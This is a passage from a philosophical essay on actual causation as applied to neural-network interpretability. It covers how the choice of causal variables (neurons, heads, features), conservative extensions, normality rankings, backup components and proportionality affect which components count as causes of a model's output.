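The obvious objection is that the larger model gives the right answer, and the smaller one differs only because it omits $R$. Defenders of relativity reply that this assumes a complete causal model of the world against which all others could be judged. If causation is understood as manipulability, it is unclear what it would mean in such a model, because there would be nothing outside the model from which to intervene.

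This reply is much weaker for neural networks. A network is finite, its equations are known, and the researcher who overwrites its activations is outside it. She can include $R$ and everything else in her model, and say that the smaller model left something out. The conflict over the third neuron is harder to dismiss this way, because both models cover the same three numbers and only divide them differently.

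### Whether every causal variable is subjective

A more radical argument concerns variables that can't be read off a network's wiring, such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Anyone who claims that a certain attention head makes a model truthful must first decide what counts as truthful. Similarly, "helpfulness" and "helpfulness that creates no legal liability for the company" are different variables. Researchers can't use the mathematics of causation to choose between them, because it applies only after the variables have been defined.

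Epidemiologists face this problem when they ask whether obesity causes death. Losing weight through exercise may affect survival differently from losing it through surgery, so the question is incomplete until they specify how the weight is lost.

Even when an algorithm selects the causal variables, people still choose the training data, the algorithm and its constraints, and they accept the results because they look right on familiar examples. If every causal variable is subjective for this reason, the best remedy is to make the choice reproducible. Researchers would describe each variable in ordinary language, have people label examples to check the description, and publish the labelling procedure with the code.

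This is good advice for a variable like helpfulness, but it would not help with the third neuron, because two researchers can agree exactly on what $n_3$ and $H_2$ are and still get opposite verdicts from their models. It also doesn't follow that the verdicts are subjective, because anyone who chooses the three neurons as variables has to accept the three pairs as causes.

### Criteria for better variables

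The opposing view holds that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, and that one can give reasons why. Most of these reasons concern how variables relate to each other, so one usually can't judge a variable in isolation.

| What a good choice of variables does | Example in a network |
|---|---|
| Gives each variable an effect that doesn't depend on how one sets it | A layer's average activation may fail, since different patterns with the same average can lead to different answers |
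| Lets one set each variable independently of the others | $n_1$ and $n_2$ pass, but $n_1$ and a mere name for $n_1+n_2$ do not |
| Uses quantities that people can measure and change | A head's output does better than a tendency to fail, which may take retraining to change |
| Yields relations that still hold when circumstances change (relation stability) | A feature that produces the wrong verb in thousands of sentences does better than one that does so in a single prompt |
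| Yields few and specific causal relations | A feature that affects only the choice of verb does better than the state of a whole layer, which affects every output |
| Doesn't hide dependencies that matter | Restricting $H_1$ to 0 and 2 hides what happens at 1 |

The sum of the three neurons passes the first test. The standard example of a variable that fails it is total cholesterol, which adds together two kinds of cholesterol with different effects on heart disease. The effect of raising the total therefore depends on which kind went up.

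Such criteria depend on a broad goal, such as explaining a system's behaviour rather than just predicting it, so a relativist may object that they depend on what an investigator happens to want. But once people agree on the goal, the system determines which variables serve it. If the goal were prediction, for instance, it would be an empirical question which variables predict best.

For the third neuron, however, the criteria conflict. The joint effect of $n_1$ and $n_3$ is visible when we use neurons as variables but not when we use heads. Heads give a simpler description, with two variables and one cause instead of three of each. We can set both kinds of variable independently. The criteria rule out many bad variables, but they don't settle the choice between neurons and heads without some way of weighing one criterion against another.

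### A theory whose verdicts stay the same

One could look for a definition of causation that gives the same answer in different models, instead of looking for the right model. Gallow (2021) proposes one in *A model-invariant theory of causation*. Removing an inessential variable from a model does not change whether one event counts as a cause of another under this definition.

On Gallow's account in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, one event produces another if an uninterrupted process carries a non-inertial state from the first to the second. A non-inertial, or deviant, state is roughly one that departs from how things would be if left alone. Whether one event produces another depends on which inessential variables the model includes along the process or feeding into it. Gallow therefore defines causation as a generalisation of production that does not depend on which of these variables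 are included.

We can test this on the third neuron using the combined model of neurons and heads, in which separate downstream units compute the two head totals. Under Halpern's definition, $H_2=1$ is part of a cause in this model, together with $n_1=1$. If we remove $n_1$ by fixing it at its actual value, so that $H_1=1+n_2$, $H_2=1$ is still part of a cause, because switching off both $H_2$ and $n_2$ lowers the total to 1. If we also remove $n_2$, $H_2=1$ is no longer part of a cause, and $H_1=2$ is the only cause among the heads.

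Removing $n_2$ changes the verdict on $H_2$. A model-invariant theory allows this change if $n_2$ is essential. If $n_2$ is inessential, the theory must give the same verdict with and without it, which would remove the conflict.

If $H_1$ is just a name for $n_1+n_2$, going from neurons to heads merges two variables into one, so a guarantee about removing variables doesn't apply to the original conflict. Applying the theory also requires specifying which states are deviant. For a neuron that is usually silent, being active is a natural candidate. For a head, the baseline could be zero or its average activation, the same choice that led two researchers with different ablation methods to disagree.

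Another option is to restrict which models count. In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald defends a new principle for when a model is apt for analysing actual causation. It addresses cases that have the same equations but seem to have different causes. For example, the antidote case has the same equations as the forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started alone, but most people call the lightning a cause of the fire and don't call the antidote a cause of the victim's survival. The standard solution is to add facts about what is normal, but McDonald thinks people who want causes to be objective have reason to resist it.

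Yet McDonald also argues, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, that a model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities. This fits the case of the head whose range was 0 to 2 in one model and 1 to 2 in another. Each model can be accurate about the possibilities it includes, even though the two imply different causes. This kind of relativity doesn't make causes a matter of opinion, but someone has to specify the possibilities.

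Philosophers have not settled on an invariant theory either. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, call Gallow's theory the strongest competitor to their own but argue that theirs agrees better with people's causal judgments.

### Counting the causes of a prediction

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, by three computer scientists at the University of Konstanz, shows how much the causal model matters in practice. The paper looks for actual causes of a neural network's predictions among the network's inputs, which are all yes-or-no variables. A separate causal model describes how those inputs depend on each other.

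The running example is a loan applicant with high income, high expenses and negative cashflow. The network gives the applicant a risk score of 0.66, and the bank treats scores of 0.5 or more as high risk. Changing high expenses to low reduces the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a but-for cause. Removing the negative cashflow brings the score below 0.5 only if one also holds another input, unsecured exposure, at its actual value. Negative cashflow is therefore a second cause, which the but-for test would miss.

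An exhaustive search must try changing each variable, holding it at its actual value and letting it follow its equation, so the number of combinations roughly triples with each added variable. The Konstanz researchers' algorithm checks many combinations at once by leaving some variables open and calculating bounds on the network's possible scores. If all the possible scores fall on the same side of the threshold, the algorithm doesn't need to check those combinations separately. Otherwise, it fixes the option for one more variable and recalculates the bounds. It starts with single variables and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found, so the causes it finds are minimal, as AC3 requires.

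With three minutes per case, the algorithm finished every test with up to 28 variables, where there are about $2.3\times10^{13}$ combinations. A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables, and all of them did at 34. With ten input variables, increasing the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden neurons had little effect on the running time. The search becomes slow when the causal model has many variables, so this method is far from able to search exactly over the individual neurons of a large language model.

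The researchers then applied the algorithm to a network that flags households in the main US food-assistance programme for a review of possible errors. Ten of each household's 20 features come directly from the records, and the eligibility rules determine the other ten from those. For the 11 distinct household profiles that the network flagged in the test data, the median number of causes was 23 with these dependencies included and 50 when the researchers treated all 20 features as independent. They classed 167 of the 1,118 causes from the independent version (14.9%) as spurious, and only 166 matched a cause from the version with dependencies.

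A cause is "spurious" here if changing the named features no longer removes the flag once one recalculates the features that depend on them. These causes satisfy all three conditions of Halpern's definition in the model with independent features, and are spurious only in the researchers' other model, where some features depend on others. The researchers say that the figure is specific to their causal model and their network, and that a more complete causal model could give a different number. Theirs leaves out deductions, state waivers and special types of household. The 14.9% therefore measures disagreement between the two models, and is an error rate only for someone who already accepts the model with dependent features.

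If the question is about households, there is good reason to treat the causes found with independent features as spurious. One of the derived features is "has an elderly or disabled member". With independent features, a household could have an elderly member but no elderly or disabled member, which breaks Halpern and Hitchcock's rule against logically related variables. However, the network receives the features as 20 separate numbers, and a programmer can feed it that impossible household. If the question is which inputs the network responds to, those causes are not spurious. Even the version with dependencies allows direct changes to derived features such as eligibility, and the researchers acknowledge that no caseworker could change eligibility without changing what determines it.

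### Disclosing the assumptions

If causes depend on the chosen model, researchers who report causes should at least state their assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose this for research on the inner workings of neural networks. A paper would state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. It would then list its assumptions in a numbered section, say what would test or count against each core assumption, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. Lin and Liu take the idea from econometrics, where stating assumptions has made disputes about causes more specific but has not ended them.

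Some argue that researchers often report a successful test without stating the assumptions that would make it meaningful. For example, if patching an attention head changes the model's answer, the effect may have passed through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. Even a large effect doesn't rule this out.

Lin and Liu checked ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a successful test as causal support without distinguishing the two. The ten papers were not a random sample, and one person classified them all. In a check of 30 papers, two people again found no such section, but they read only the titles, abstracts and basic publication details. They could easily have missed a section in the main text, so this result adds little to the first.

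Lin and Liu answer several objections. One is that the field is engineering rather than causal science, and they reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. They also accept that the new sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for substantive assumptions.

A harder objection is that disclosing assumptions doesn't help an investigator choose between conflicting accounts. Suppose one engineer reports that the second head helped cause a failure, another reports that it didn't, and both state every assumption. For patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions: that the chosen components account for all the causal routes, that patching doesn't open up new ones, and that the measurement captures the behaviour in question. None of these concerns the choice between heads and neurons, so both engineers could disclose the same assumptions and still disagree.

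If both reports also listed their variables, a colleague deciding what to repair could at least see why they differ. If she can switch off only whole heads, she can follow the head model and switch off the first head. If she can also switch off single neurons, both reports describe repairs that would work, and she needs another reason to choose between them.

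## The view that the right verdicts survive added variables

When two models imply different causes for the same event, one of them may have left out a relevant variable. The three-variable model of the broken bottle did not distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, but adding two variables did. This suggests that we can choose between conflicting verdicts by continuing to add variables and trusting the verdicts that stop changing. Halpern and Hitchcock count this kind of stability among the grounds for defending a model, and Halpern later proved several results about when verdicts are stable.

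A refinement must not change the story. Suppose someone adds a variable that copies Billy's throw and can break the bottle by itself. Billy's throw becomes a cause, but only because it now has a new way of breaking the bottle. Halpern therefore looks at conservative extensions. A model $M'$ is a conservative extension of $M$ if it has the same exogenous variables, keeps every endogenous variable of $M$, and leaves all relations among them unchanged. Formally, for every context $u$, every old variable $X$ and every setting $\vec{w}$ of the other old variables $\vec{W}$,

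$$(M,u)\models[\vec{W}\leftarrow\vec{w}](X=x)\quad\text{if and only if}\quad(M',u)\models[\vec{W}\leftarrow\vec{w}](X=x).$$

Halpern compares adding variables to looking through a better magnifying glass. We may see new variables, but any experiment on the old ones gives the same result as before.

Conservative extensions are easy to find in neural networks. A researcher can build a causal model with variables for a few attention heads and let the rest of the network respond as it normally would. If she then adds a variable for another head, the extension is automatically conservative, because the network does the same calculation whether or not her model includes that head.

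But two conservative extensions of one model can give different verdicts. Halpern discusses a lamp with three switches, each in position $-1$, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. One switch is at 1 and the other two are at $-1$, so the lamp is on, and under the modified definition the odd switch (the one at 1) is not a cause. With three switches and three positions, this rule is equivalent to the lamp being on if at least one position is unused. Suppose we add a variable for each position that records whether it is unused. If we move the odd switch from 1 to 0, position 1 becomes unused and the lamp stays on. But if we also hold "position 1 is unused" at its actual value, false, the lamp goes out, so the odd switch is now a cause. If the added variables instead record whether two switches share a position, the odd switch is still not a cause.

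Halpern responds that these are two different stories, and that a modeller should include variables for the mechanism. He doesn't require such variables to correspond to anything physical, but adding one commits the modeller to being able to intervene on it. For a network, we can check whether some component tracks unused positions and whether a researcher can overwrite it.

### Verdicts that never settle

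Halpern shows that the verdict on whether an event was a cause may never settle, however many variables are added to the model. He constructs an infinite sequence of models, each a conservative extension of the one before, in which the verdict alternates between no and yes.

The series starts with two variables, $C$ and $E$, both equal to 1 and neither affecting the other. Next comes a variable $X$, which is 1 in the actual context, and then a variable $Y$ with the equation $Y=X$. Only the equation for $E$ changes along the way:

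| Model | $E$ is 0 only if | $C=1$ under the 2005 version | $C=1$ under the modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ and $E$ | never, in this context | not a cause | not part of a cause |
| $X$ added | $C=0$ and $X=0$ | a cause | part of a cause, with $X=1$ |
| $Y$ added | $C=X=Y=0$, or $C=1$ and $X\neq Y$ | not a cause | not part of a cause |

Adding $X$ shows that $E$ never depended on $C$, because $X$ was enough to produce $E$. The model now has the same form as the three-variable model of the bottle. Under the 2005 version, we can set $X$ to 0, and then $E$ depends on $C$.

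Once we add $Y$, $C=1$ no longer counts as a cause of $E$. Now $E$ depends on $C$ only if we set both $X$ and $Y$ to 0. The sufficiency condition requires $E$ to still occur with $C$ at 1, even if we return only one of $X$ and $Y$ to its actual value. But then $X$ and $Y$ differ and $E$ does not occur, so the condition fails. Adding another variable that works like $X$ makes $C=1$ a cause again, adding another like $Y$ undoes this, and so on.

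Halpern's proof uses the 2005 version, and its witnesses set $X$ to a value it did not have. The modified definition forbids this, but whether $C=1$ is part of a cause can still alternate forever in the same series. Once we add $X$, the pair $C=1\wedge X=1$ is an actual cause, because setting both to 0 removes $E$ and neither change is enough alone. Once we add $Y$, setting $Y$ to 0 removes $E$ by itself, and so does setting $X$ to 0 while holding $Y$ at 1. AC3 then rules out every larger set that contains $X=1$ or $Y=1$, and $C=1$ is no longer part of any cause.

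Complete causes are more stable under the modified definition. Suppose that changing one variable removes the effect while certain others stay at their actual values. In a conservative extension, the old variables respond exactly as before, so the same change still removes the effect. A single-variable cause therefore remains a cause however many variables we add. A single variable that isn't a cause can become one. A joint cause can lose its status if, with a new variable added, changing only part of the cause is enough to remove the effect. It can't then regain that status.

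If a researcher has shown that one attention head's activation was a cause by itself, adding more of the network to her model will not overturn that result. An added variable might still overturn a finding that the head was not a cause. The guarantee for positive results does not cover merging variables or changing the values they can take.

In the small network, for example, if separate units compute the head totals, adding the neurons that feed them is a conservative extension, and it makes the second head's value, $H_2=1$, part of a cause. So far we have no way to decide whether to stop adding variables there.

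Halpern finds the alternation "somewhat disconcerting" but doesn't think it matters much in practice. A child may believe that throwing a rock shatters a bottle, and later learn that the rock has to hit it. After a few such discoveries, most features one could still add matter only in highly abnormal circumstances, or we would probably have noticed them sooner.

This reassurance seems weaker for a network than for a bottle. People have long experience with breaking bottles, but nobody may have examined the relevant parts of a language model yet.

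Because a network has a finite number of components, adding them one at a time eventually produces a final model, but that model is final only for one way of dividing up the calculation.

### Ranking situations by how normal they are

Halpern restores stability by ranking worlds, which are complete assignments of values to the endogenous variables, by how normal or typical they are. Some pairs of worlds may not be comparable. The stricter definition of a cause accepts a witness only if the world it leads to is at least as normal as the actual one. This reflects a finding from psychology that people explain events by imagining unusual features replaced with usual ones, rather than the reverse.

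Under the 2005 version, this normality requirement stops the bodyguard's antidote from being a cause of the victim's survival. The witness is a scenario with poison in the coffee, and it is ruled out because it is less normal than what actually happened.

Adding a variable that records whether the antidote neutralised any poison, which it did not, also solves this case. The antidote is then no longer a cause under the 2005 version, or part of a cause under the modified definition. Some philosophers conclude that better variables make normality unnecessary. Halpern disagrees, partly because people do seem to consider what is normal, and partly because nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace normality.

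Halpern gets stability by assuming that it is abnormal for a new variable to violate its equation. Specifically, no world where a new variable differs from the value its equation gives can be at least as normal as the actual world. The extension must also preserve how settings of the old variables compare in normality with what actually happened. Under these assumptions, a single-variable event that is not a cause in the original model is not a cause in the extension.

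As long as the new variables follow their equations, the old ones behave as they did before. A new witness therefore has to set some new variable to a value that its equation would not have given, and the assumption rules out exactly those worlds. The same argument works for the modified definition. Single-variable causes already survive added variables under that definition, so with the assumption its single-variable verdicts cannot change in either direction.

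Adding variables can still change whether events count as a joint cause, but not endlessly. Halpern proves that an event cannot go from cause to non-cause and back to cause, though it can go from non-cause to cause and back to non-cause. In his example, two scanners record the same vote. Under the 2005 version, the pair of scanner readings is at first not a cause of the candidate's victory, because one reading is a cause by itself. Adding a variable makes that reading no longer a cause, and the pair becomes one. Adding another variable makes the pair no longer a cause.

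Halpern admits that the assumption is strong. Worlds do not include the exogenous variables, so a ranking of worlds would not normally depend on the context. If we require new variables to obey their equations in this context, we treat whatever they did on this occasion as normal. He thinks this is often reasonable, because the variables we leave out are typically those that did what we expected. If a modeller adds a long list of assassins who might have come but did not, their absence is normal, and adding them shouldn't make the antidote part of a cause.

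### A head with a backup

A backup component is not like an absent assassin. Suppose that head $A$ has the value 2 on some prompt, and that a later head $B$ makes up whatever $A$ fails to supply:

$$B=2-A,\qquad F=1\text{ if }A+B\ge2.$$

Both heads can take the values 0, 1 and 2. On this prompt $A=2$ and $B=0$, and the network fails.

| Model | What happens when $A$ is set to 0 | Is $A=2$ a cause? |
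|---|---|---|
| $B$ left out | $B$ rises to 2 unseen, and the network still fails | No |
| $B$ included and held at 0 | The total falls to 0, and the failure disappears | Yes |
| $B$ included, but violating its equation is abnormal | The witness with $A=0$ and $B=0$ doesn't count | No |

So the condition that makes verdicts stable also rules out as a cause any head whose backup would have fully replaced it. It rules out $B$ too, since $B$ contributed nothing, and it rules out the two heads as a joint cause, because setting both to 0 violates $B$'s equation as well. The failure then has no cause among the heads, even though one of them supplied the entire total.

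An engineer might accept this, because the network will go on failing if she switches off $A$, and a report that names only $A$ would lead her to the wrong repair. But she would learn more from a report that $A$ caused the failure and that $B$ would cause it if $A$ were switched off. She could then switch off both.

The broken bottle is a stronger reason to consider the acquittal a defect. Suppose we start with the three-variable model, add the two variables for the hits, and make it abnormal for the hits to violate their equations. Under the modified definition, in the only witness for Suzy's throw alone, Billy throws and his rock doesn't hit the bottle, although nothing else hit it first, which violates the equation for Billy's hit. Suzy's throw is therefore not a cause by itself. The cause is again the pair of throws, the result that the new variables were supposed to correct. The 2005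 version avoids this because it has another witness, in which neither child throws and both hits follow their equations.

The condition also preserves the verdicts of whichever description came first. In the combined model of neurons and heads, separate units compute the head totals. If we start with the heads and add the neurons, it is abnormal for a neuron to be off on this prompt, so the third neuron is not part of any cause. If we start with the neurons and add the heads, we may switch neurons off as long as the head totals change to match. All three pairs of neurons are then causes, and the third neuron belongs to two of them. The final models have the same variables and equations. They differ only in what counts as abnormal, which depends on which variables we added last. We therefore can't use this kind of stability to decide whether to begin with neurons or heads.

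Halpern also considers grading causes by their most normal witness, rather than rejecting abnormal witnesses. Head $A$ would then still be a cause, but would rank below a head without a backup. This keeps the information that the engineer needs but gives up the stability result, which depends on rejecting the witness.

Others doubt that normality helps the theory at all. Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality* has one chapter on normality and another on choosing models. In *Review of Joseph Halpern, Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour (2018) argue that the various normality conditions undermine the theory's treatment of some of the book's own cases. They also find the results implausible without those conditions.

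### Evidence that networks repair themselves

Backups are more than a minor worry because trained networks have them. Wang and colleagues described backup behaviour in a language model in 2022, and McGrath and colleagues studied it across whole layers in 2023, calling it the "Hydra effect".

They used prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball). For each layer, they compared the direct effect on the score of the model's top-scoring word with the total effect, which includes how later layers respond when that layer is ablated. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer might be expected to disrupt the later layers that depend on it as well. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers.

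Head $A$ has the same pattern in an extreme form. It contributes 2 directly, and ablating it lowers the total by 0.

To find out where the missing effect went, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer and remeasured every later layer's contribution. In one example, they ablated layer 18, and attention layer 20's contribution rose substantially while most other attention layers hardly changed. The later MLP layers, which normally pushed the favoured word's score down, also pushed less hard when the ablated layer was no longer raising it. A component can therefore seem unimportant because something replaces it or because something stops opposing it.

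The model had backups even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues call their individual examples "largely anecdotal", but they also analysed all the layers on the full set of prompts. Compensation was only partial on average, so real layers are not as perfectly backed up as head $A$.

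These measurements are of whole layers. We can see a backup only if the causal model separates it from the component it replaces. If we merged layers 18 and 20 into one variable, the compensation would happen inside that variable, and ablating it would remove both layers' contributions.

### What single ablations miss

Mueller treats backups as cases of preemption, like Suzy's rock arriving before Billy's. He says ordinary ablation finds the main component but misses the backup, which appears only after the main component is ablated. This is right if the backup compensates only partly. If it compensates fully, as for head $A$, ablating the main component doesn't change the output, so the researcher misses both.

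Overdetermination is harder to detect. Suppose two neurons feed a third, whose activation is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is $-3$ plus 6 for each of the two neurons that is on. The activation is almost exactly 1 with both on, 0.95 with one on, and 0.05 with neither on. When both are on, ablating either one alone lowers the activation by only about 0.05, so a researcher could easily conclude that neither matters.

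Testing every combination of components would solve the problem, but there are far too many. Mueller suggests a greedy search over sets, adding one component at a time. He also suggests injecting high activations into inactive components to see whether the behaviour appears. Injection would show that either neuron is sufficient. However, it would also pick out a backup that did nothing on the given prompt, because it finds components that can produce the behaviour, whether or not they did so on that prompt.

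Mueller argues that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The search would then miss causes systematically, which is harder to accept than missing a few in so large a search. One could also object that effects in networks are a matter of degree, so even a redundant component has some effect. But researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold, which again makes whether a component counts as a cause a yes-or-no question.

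Still, Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model; the evidence for backup components was better. Redundancy is common, but the effects of components that promote the same answer often add up, in which case each component makes a measurable difference.

Mueller's other problem is about chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival, since the hiker would have lived without it. The modified definition gives the same verdict, whether or not we hold the ducking fixed.

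Circuits consist of many such links, so the first component in a chain isn't necessarily a cause of the answer. Mueller gives a condition, due to Halpern, under which it is. Every value of the middle variable must result from some setting of the first, and every path from the first variable to the last must go through the middle one. Single neurons and heads will rarely meet this condition, because many other components influence the middle variable and many paths go around it. The whole running sum after a layer is more likely to lie on every path, but such a large unit is hard to interpret. So whether causes can be chained together also depends on the level of description.

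Keeping only the components that affect the final answer is not a good solution either. Earlier researchers had traced how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list with "4". Their circuit contained a feature for counting upwards that had no apparent cause, because the method had dropped components with little effect on the answer. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's activation as the effect. The new circuit ran from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences. These components cause the counting feature to activate, but a list of the answer's causes would omit them.

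### Relations that hold in many circumstances

The philosopher James Woodward uses "stability" in a different sense, for causal relations that continue to hold when background circumstances change. His sense is about how many situations a general claim such as "this head causes this kind of failure" covers, whereas Halpern's results are about whether one event still counts as a cause when we add variables.

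Pressing a car's accelerator pedal causes the car to speed up, although it would not if someone had disconnected the pedal from the motor. On Woodward's theory, the general claim behind a minimally adequate explanation only has to hold in some circumstances, including the actual ones. But an explanation is better if the claim holds in more circumstances, especially ones we consider important.

Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, illustrate this with a gene that makes people take risks. Mary has the gene and went bungee-jumping. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" is true only where people can afford it and have somewhere to jump. "The gene causes risk-taking" also covers people who drive recklessly instead, and it explains Mary's behaviour better. It would still explain her behaviour better if every carrier lived near a bungee site and the two claims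 were equally reliable in practice. Similarly, an attention head's effect may look stable on a set of prompts that never activates its backup.

Blanchard and colleagues argue that two virtues are involved, breadth and guidance. Breadth means holding in more circumstances. Thrombosis causes pulmonary embolisms in every case where pregnancy does, and also when smoking or birth control pills caused the thrombosis, so the claim about thrombosis is broader. Guidance means including the conditions that the relation needs. "High low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" covers no more cases than "high cholesterol causes heart disease", but it specifies which kind of cholesterol has to be high.

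Head $A$ shows that a verdict can be stable even when the relation behind it is fragile. Under the modified definition without a normality condition, once $B$ is in the model, $A=2$ is a cause of the failure and remains one in every further conservative extension. But changing $A$ prevents the failure only if something stops $B$ from responding, which doesn't happen when the network runs normally.

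Guidance supports saying that $A$ causes the failure as long as $B$ cannot take over. Breadth favours a different variable, the total $A+B$. If a later unit computes this total, setting it below 2 prevents the failure whichever head supplied it. The total is a but-for cause, it remains one when we add the heads as variables, and its relation to the failure doesn't depend on the backup. Breadth could also favour large components over neurons in real models, where circuits of whole components seem to vary less across inputs. But a researcher who reports only the total cannot say which head produced the failure.

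## The view that a cause should match its effect in detail

Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* gives the example of a 32-pound picture that falls from a hook that can hold up to 20 pounds. The weight of 32 pounds is a but-for cause of the fall, since a 10-pound picture would have stayed up. But a 25-pound picture would have fallen too, so it seems better to say that the picture fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds.

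Philosophers call this kind of match between cause and effect proportionality. If it is a real requirement, it might help us choose between neurons, heads and features, because some of the causes in the small network include detail that was not needed to produce the failure.

### Yablo's version and Woodward's

Stephen Yablo introduced proportionality in "Mental Causation" (1992) to answer the worry that if brain states already cause our movements, mental states play no part in causing them. According to Menzies's summary in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, Yablo argued that a specific property does not prevent a more general one from having an influence, and that mental properties may be related to neural ones as general properties are to specific ones. Yablo's best-known example is Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target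 and pecks. Woodward's post *Proportionality* (2021) reports that Yablo thinks the red colour caused the pecking and the scarlet colour did not.

Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, gives an exact condition. One event screens off another from an effect if the effect would still have happened had the first event occurred without the second. A more general event counts as a part of a more specific one, so being red is part of being scarlet. An event then causes an effect only if

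- none of the event's own parts screens it off, and
- it screens off everything that it is part of.

The first clause removes unneeded detail, and the second ensures that enough detail remains. If the target had been a different shade of red, Sophie would still have pecked. Red therefore screens off scarlet, so scarlet fails the first clause.

Woodward's version is about variables. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, quotes his 2010 condition, an ideal that a causal claim should at least approximate. The claim should (a) convey accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would have been different, and (b) convey only that information, so that every alternative state of the cause goes with a change in the effect. She takes this to mean that the values of the cause and effect must match one to one. For example,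 "more than 20 pounds" matches "falls", and "20 pounds or less" matches "stays up".

Woodward later dropped clause (b). Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, traces the change to an example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, in which a quantity $Y$ is 6 both when $X$ is 3 and when $X$ is 22. It would be odd to say that "$Y$ was 6 because $X$ was 3" is a worse explanation than "because $X$ was either 3 or 22". In Woodward's revised version, one choice of cause variable is better than another to the extent that the resulting claims avoid falsehoods and omissions. The variable may now include distinctions that make no difference to the effect.

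### The threshold in the small network

The feature $f$ counts how many of the three neurons are on. It was 3 on this prompt, and the network fails when $f$ is 2 or more.

| $f$ | Does the network fail? | Is $f=3$? | Is $f\ge2$? | Is $f\ge1$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no | no |
| 1 | no | no | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A proportional description is true in exactly the rows where the network fails. The description $f=3$ is too specific because $f=2$ would also have produced the failure, and $f\ge1$ is too general because $f=1$ would not have. Only $f\ge2$ matches in every row. Yablo's test gives the same result. If $f$ had been at least 2 without being 3, the network would still have failed, so $f\ge2$ screens off $f=3$. If $f$ had been at least 1 without being at least 2, the network would not have failed, so $f\ge1$ isn't enough.

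The neuron pairs match less well. The network fails on four of the eight settings, and only two of those have both $n_1$ and $n_2$ on, so naming this pair as the cause leaves out the failures that the other pairs would produce. The description $f\ge2$ is true in all four failing settings and in no others. It also screens off the pair, because if $f$ had been at least 2 without both $n_1$ and $n_2$ being on, one of them would have been on together with $n_3$, and the network would still have failed. The feature is therefore the more proportional cause.

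We could say the same thing about the neurons with "or": $n_1$ and $n_2$ were on, or $n_1$ and $n_3$, or $n_2$ and $n_3$. But under Halpern's definition, we can only list the three pairs separately. We can't call "at least one of these pairs" a cause unless we add a variable for it.

Among the heads, $H_1=2$ was the only actual cause, but it is too specific in the same way as $f=3$. As long as $H_2$ stays at 1, the description of the first head that matches the failure is "$H_1\ge1$", which depends on the value of $H_2$. So in the head model, we can rule out $H_2$ as a cause only by citing a higher value of $H_1$ than the failure needed on that prompt.

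Hitchcock objects that an explanation can have two parts, one giving the actual weight, 32 pounds, and the other an equation in which the hook fails above 20 pounds. Together they contain nothing false and omit nothing about how falling depends on weight. A causal model already has this form. It gives $f=3$ as a value and keeps the threshold in the equation for $F$, so $f=3$ is no worse a cause there than $f\ge2$. Hitchcock thinks philosophers have missed this because they expect the cause alone to convey both what happened and how the effect depends on it.

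Woodward mostly agrees, but says this leaves open how much detail to use. The pressure of a dilute gas depends, to a very good approximation, on its temperature and volume. Someone who explains the pressure by giving those need not add the positions of the molecules, though there may be nothing wrong with doing so. By this standard, we may use $f$ and leave out the neurons, but we don't have to.

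*Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, points out that without clause (b), a complete description in fundamental physics would satisfy proportionality best. Woodward answers that nobody ever has such a description, so the best available explanations are always at a higher level. That answer doesn't apply to a neural network, because researchers can record every activation and know every equation. His revised version therefore gives them no reason to prefer the feature to a full neuron model.

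### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality either fails to favour general explanations or favours absurdly general ones. She starts with the alternative to the cause, which most discussions leave unspecified. Suppose we say that Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet rather than cyan. Scarlet goes with pecking and cyan with not pecking, so the values match one to one, just as "red" and "not red" do. Woodward's 2010 condition therefore cannot rank one explanation above the other.

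The trick works for any effect. One pairs the actual state, in as much detail as one likes, with any other detailed state in which the effect would not have occurred. In the network, "$f$ was 3 rather than 0" and "$H_1$ was 2 rather than 0" both match the failure perfectly.

Defenders of proportionality could add that the values of the cause must cover all the circumstances that might bring about the effect or its absence. Franklin-Hall calls this requirement exhaustivity and suspects that they had it in mind already. It favours "red" over "scarlet rather than cyan", because the values "red" and "not red" also cover crimson, green and purple. But if Sophie would also have pecked when someone fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum, the best explanation of her pecking would be that she saw a red target or received food, a tickle or a shock, even though she only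 saw a red target. Similarly, an ecologist who explains a shortage of rabbits by a boom in foxes would have to add floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes that collapse the warrens. Franklin-Hall says that explanations this abstract cause "a kind of explanatory hypoxia".

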